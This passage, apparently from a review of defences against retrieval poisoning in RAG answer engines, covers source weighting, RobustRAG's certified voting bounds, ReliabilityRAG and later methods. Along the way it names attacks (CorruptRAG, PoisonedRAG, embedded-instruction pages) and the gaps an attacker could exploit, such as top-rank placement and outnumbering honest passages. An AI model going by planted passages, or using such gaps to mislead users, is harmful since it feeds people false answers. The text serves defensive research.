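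An operator could give new sites a medium weight and adjust it as evidence arrives. But attackers can open a new site whenever an old one is downgraded, so a generous starting weight helps them as well as legitimate newcomers. Some caution about new sites is reasonable for health advice and support phone numbers, where mistakes can do serious harm and official pages usually exist, but it makes less sense for local news.

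### Who sets the weights

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose their priors by hand and acknowledge that nobody has checked them against an independent measure of credibility. For the other methods, Shen and colleagues rely on the search engine for this judgment, Li and Chen on the people who rate documents, Hwang and colleagues on the majority of sources, and Jiang and colleagues on a language model.

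Broad categories are easy to agree on but can score unreliable sources above reliable ones. Under the health priors, the Hanover Institute's mass-produced reports would probably count as the work of an organisation and get 0.70, while a careful independent blogger would get 0.50. A government ministry that spreads propaganda would get 0.90. The priors were meant for medicine, where trusting government agencies is usually sensible, and an operator should not reuse them for politics.

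Rating each publisher separately avoids this, but somebody has to do the rating, and many sites are unrated. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated only about half of the sources in Grossman and colleagues' audit. Hwang and colleagues add that a source with a good reputation can still be wrong. Ratings can also be challenged, as NewsGuard's chatbot tests were in its dispute with Alyukov and colleagues over the Pravda audit.

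Companies that run answer engines can have a conflict of interest when they weight sources. Google, for example, would have to set a weight for YouTube, which it owns and Gemini cites. Publishing the weights would let outsiders spot favouritism and let publishers appeal. It would also show attackers which sites are most worth targeting, though they can already learn much of that from what the engines cite.

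Source weights are easier to justify inside a company than in a public answer engine. The owner of a shared folder can decide that a signed policy counts for more than a draft, and that only the finance department's files count for sales figures. Employees may dispute a choice, but they know who made it and whom to ask for a correction. Users of a public answer engine usually know neither, and on contested political questions they may not accept any single set of weights. On those questions, showing users the disagreement and who is on each side would be more honest than using hidden weights to choose an answer.

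## Guarantees: what can be proved about a bounded number of poisoned documents

Certified robustness is a proof that no attacker can change an answer by planting up to a stated number of documents, whatever those documents contain. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built the first RAG system with such a proof, RobustRAG. The proof covers an attacker who knows the defence, the model, the corpus and the user's question, and who can place the planted passages at any rank. The only limit is that at most k′ of the k retrieved passages can be planted.

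This proof does not work for an ordinary RAG system because the generator reads all the passages together, so one passage can change how the model treats the rest. The CorruptRAG attack exploited this with a passage that described the correct answer as outdated. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers with a fixed rule. If the system retrieves ten passages, one poisoned passage can corrupt only one of the ten answers.

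### The lead that a vote needs

For multiple-choice questions, the rule is a simple majority vote. Suppose that a passages support the right answer and b support the most popular wrong one. The system still retrieves k passages after an attack, so each planted passage pushes out an existing one. In the worst case, the planted passage votes for the wrong answer and the one it displaces would have voted for the right answer. The right answer is certain to win if

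a − k′ > b + k′, which means a − b > 2k′

Take ten passages, of which seven support the right answer, two support a wrong one and one gives no answer.

| Planted passages | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

The original lead of five is more than twice two but less than twice three, so the guarantee covers two planted passages.

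The check can be less strict when an attacker only adds passages, because new passages displace only the lowest-ranked ones. Xiang and colleagues therefore ignore the bottom k′ passages and require a lead of more than k′ votes among the rest. If the three lowest-ranked passages in the example were the abstention and the two wrong votes, the right answer would still win 7 to 3 after three injections. An attacker who edits existing pages can choose which votes to change, so the full margin of 2k′ applies.

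An operator can also apply the same arithmetic to an observed vote. If the winning answer leads by more than 2k′ votes, an attacker with k′ passages cannot have changed the winner. The answer may still be wrong, since unpoisoned pages can contain the same mistake.

### Combining answers written in free text

Simple voting fails when one answer is "Mount Everest" and another is "Everest is the highest", because a program would count them as different. RobustRAG has two other rules for such answers. The first, keyword aggregation, works as follows:

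1. The model answers from each passage separately or replies that it does not know. Let n be the number of passages that produce an answer.
2. The system extracts keywords and key phrases from each answer and counts each one once per answer, so repeating a name within a passage gains nothing.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least μ answers, where μ = min(αn, β).
4. The model receives the question and the remaining keywords, but no passages, and writes the final answer.

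For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. If all ten passages produce an answer, the threshold μ is 2, so a name that appears in only one planted passage never reaches the final step. If only five produce an answer, μ falls to 1 and the planted name can reach that step.

To certify a question, the researchers find the keywords that an attacker could push over the threshold and have the model answer from every combination of them. The question is certified only if every answer is right. Fifteen such keywords give 32,768 combinations, and the researchers treat questions with more than fifteen as uncertified.

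The second rule, decoding aggregation, combines the passages while the model writes:

1. For each passage separately, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token, given the question and the answer so far.
2. The system adds up each token's probabilities across the passages.
3. If the top token leads the second by more than a threshold η, the system writes it. Otherwise, it writes the token that the model would choose without any passages.
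4. The system repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so each poisoned passage can change the lead by at most 1. If the top token leads by more than η + k′ among the remaining honest passages, the attacker cannot change which token is chosen. With a somewhat smaller lead, the attacker might force a switch to the token the model would choose without passages, but cannot insert a new one, so the proof must cover both possible continuations. With an even smaller lead, certification fails.

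### Certified and ordinary accuracy

Xiang and colleagues used the top ten Google results for each of 100 questions per question set and 50 biography requests, then calculated how RobustRAG would perform if one of the ten passages were planted. The table gives their results with Llama-2-7B. The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the last shows a score out of 100 from a judge model. "Ordinary" means without an attack.

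| Task | No defence, ordinary | Keywords, ordinary | Keywords, certified | Decoding, ordinary | Decoding, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA (news) | 61 | 64 | 34 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions | 57 | 56 | 31 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 70.6 | 38.8 |

The 38.8 figure is estimated from a sample of the possible answers. Voting did much better on a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, with 78% ordinary accuracy and 69% certified accuracy. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when answers are free text.

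Certified accuracy is a minimum, and actual attacks did less damage than it allows. With Mistral-7B and keyword aggregation, certified accuracy on RealtimeQA was 38%, but the system answered 72% of the questions correctly under two attacks. Either the attacks were far from the worst possible or the proof is too cautious, and the experiment does not show which.

Guarantees are weaker against edits to existing passages, which is how an attacker would exploit Wikipedia, than against planted ones. With Mistral-7B, certified accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 26% to 20% with keyword aggregation and from 29% to 13% with decoding aggregation. Guarantees also weaken as the number of planted passages grows. With three planted passages out of ten, certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed above 50%, but with five, keyword aggregation's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA fell to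 zero.

The loss in ordinary accuracy was small for Llama-2-7B on short answers, but GPT-3.5 dropped from 65.4% to 56.4% on RealtimeQA. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The slowdown is less than tenfold because each separate call reads only one passage.

Certification requires the clean passages and the right answer, so researchers can do it for test questions but operators cannot do it for live ones. A user cannot tell from a certified accuracy of 34% whether a particular answer is among the 34%.

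### Bringing source reliability into the bound

ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict one another, and it has a proof of how much poisoning it can withstand. RA-RAG, which weights votes by source, has no such proof.

Shen and colleagues prove that if the contradiction checker is perfect and fewer than half the pages are poisoned, the largest consistent set contains exactly the honest pages. Honest pages do not contradict one another, so they form a consistent set with more than half the pages. A poisoned page contradicts every honest one, so any consistent set that includes a poisoned page contains only poisoned pages and is smaller.

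For checkers that make mistakes, as real ones do, the team prove that the chance of selecting a poisoned page shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows, provided that at most a fifth are poisoned and errors are rare enough. With ten pages, two of them poisoned, the proof applies only if the checker wrongly reports a contradiction in fewer than 6.25% of pairs of honest pages. Even then, the proven upper limit on the failure rate is above 50%, so it guarantees little for a list that short.

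The results are more encouraging in a simulation where the checker reports false contradictions in 5% of honest pairs and misses contradictions in 20% or 40% of mixed pairs. Poisoned pages almost never got in until about three of ten pages, or seven of 20, were poisoned. But both the proof and the simulation treat the checker's errors as independent, and an attacker whose wording fools the checker against one honest page will probably fool it against others.

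For longer lists, Shen and colleagues replace the limit on the number of poisoned pages with a limit on their weight. The system repeatedly draws a small sample of pages, choosing higher-weighted pages more often, and answers from each sample. If poisoned pages hold a share w of the total weight, the chance that a sample of m pages contains none of them is

p = (1 − w)ᵐ

If p is above one half, the chance that clean samples fail to form a majority after T draws is at most

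exp( −2T · (p − ½)² )

Suppose poisoned pages hold 10% of the sampling weight (w = 0.1) and the system draws 20 samples of two pages each. The chance that a given sample contains no poisoned page is then p = 0.81, and the chance that clean samples fail to form a majority is at most 2.1%. With two-page samples, the guarantee disappears once poisoned pages hold about 29% of the weight. The final answer also depends on how well the system combines the samples.

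In the experiments, each page had 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. With 50 pages, the first has about 10% of the total weight and the last ten together have about 1%, so an attacker would gain more from one page in first place than from ten at the bottom.

The top position was a bigger weakness in practice than in the 2.1% example. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a poisoned page in first place reached the final selection for 61.4% of questions, compared with 12.3% from rank 25 and 0.8% from rank 50. Many unpoisoned pages were irrelevant, and the system removes those that give no answer, which leaves the poisoned page with a larger share of the weight.

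The table compares the ten-page version, which does not use weights, with RobustRAG's keyword version. GPT-4o-mini generated the answers, and the attack embedded an instruction in one page.

| Task and system | No attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
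| Biographies, no defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG keeps nearly all the ordinary accuracy because the generator reads the selected pages together in the last step, but this also makes its protection less complete. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a page could look harmless when the model reads it alone and mislead the model once other pages are present, a case their proof does not cover. RobustRAG's proof does cover it, provided that each passage stays separate.

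### Later proofs with weaker conclusions

Some newer methods prove guarantees other than an unchanged answer. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) limits how far poisoning can move the vector of the retrieved text. It forms every possible group of three from eight retrieved passages and finds the group nearest to the majority. The generator then works from a weighted average of that group's vectors.

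The proof requires most groups to contain no poisoned passages. One poisoned passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers only one poisoned passage out of eight. The study describes its tests as 20% poisoned, which for eight passages is between one and two.

For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, the average limit on the shift was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so a shift of 70 degrees could easily change the answer. The measured results are more useful than this bound. In the same test, PRA-RAG held the attack to a 1% success rate with 62% accuracy, compared with 9% and 66% for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question and RobustRAG took 27.

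*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter selects only clean documents if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned and the poisoned ones lie far enough from the clean ones in the internal vectors of a second model. An operator cannot check the second condition without already knowing which documents are poisoned, and Quan and colleagues do not claim that it holds for every false document.

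### Testing the assumptions

An operator has to guess the number of poisoned passages. Xiang and colleagues argue that it will usually be small in web search because getting many pages into the top results is hard. That is plausible for new websites, but less so for edits to pages that already rank well, or for scammers who publish fake support phone numbers in bulk. In a shared company folder, one employee could add ten files, but the operator could allow each author only one vote. That limit is much harder to enforce on the web, where one person can run many sites.

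The guarantees also depend on the number of passages, not the number of independent sources. If the seven correct votes in the earlier example came from newspapers that had reprinted one agency report, an attacker who fooled the agency would gain all seven. Merging the copies avoids this but shrinks the correct answer's lead. If the seven articles came from three original reports, the vote would be 3 to 2, too close to guarantee the correct answer against even one planted passage. *GuardRAG* (2026), a filter without a proof, can mistake honest documents that agree for coordinated poison, as TRACE can.

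These methods work poorly for recommendations. Keyword aggregation could keep out an invented product that only one page mentions, as in the Cornell team's attack, but it would also drop a good restaurant that only one customer had described. ReliabilityRAG relies on contradictions between pages, and two pages that recommend different restaurants don't contradict each other. Shen and colleagues expect a page promoting a product to contradict the honest pages, which is reasonable for a query like "the best-selling car" but not for "good places for brunch".

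As with HODOR, answering from each passage separately causes trouble when the evidence for a question is spread over several passages. RobustRAG can put passages into groups of three, but ten passages make only four groups, so one poisoned passage can spoil a quarter of the answers. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but did not test this.

The measured loss on such questions varies by model. On unattacked HotpotQA questions, Tan and colleagues found that RobustRAG lowered Vicuna-7B's accuracy from 55% to 44%, but Mistral-7B scored 57% with it and 55% without.

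### When the attacker supplies most of the evidence

No voting rule can help once planted passages outnumber the useful honest ones. Suppose seven passages give answer X and three give answer Y. An attacker could have planted either the three or the seven, with the rest being honest. The system receives identical passages either way, so any rule that uses only the passages must give the same answer in both cases. If it is right when the planted passages are in the minority, it is wrong when they are in the majority.

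Irrelevant passages add no votes for the correct answer, so an attacker may need to plant very few. In Shen and colleagues' tests, only 26% of the documents retrieved for RealtimeQA and 31% of those for Natural Questions contained the right answer word for word. With ten retrieved documents, that is about three correct votes. A 3-to-0 vote withstands one planted passage, but a 2-to-0 vote can become a tie if the planted passage displaces a correct one.

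On a subject almost nobody has written about, such as Germain's invented hot-dog championship, the planted page supplies the only vote, so its answer wins. ReliabilityRAG's weights do not help, because they only compare pages with one another.

A system can still refuse to answer unless more than k′ passages agree. If the attacker controls at most k′ passages, every answer the system gives has support from at least one honest passage. With k′ = 1, the system would not give an answer supported only by Germain's page. It would also reject a correct answer that appears on only one page, and an attacker could defeat the rule by getting a second malicious page retrieved.
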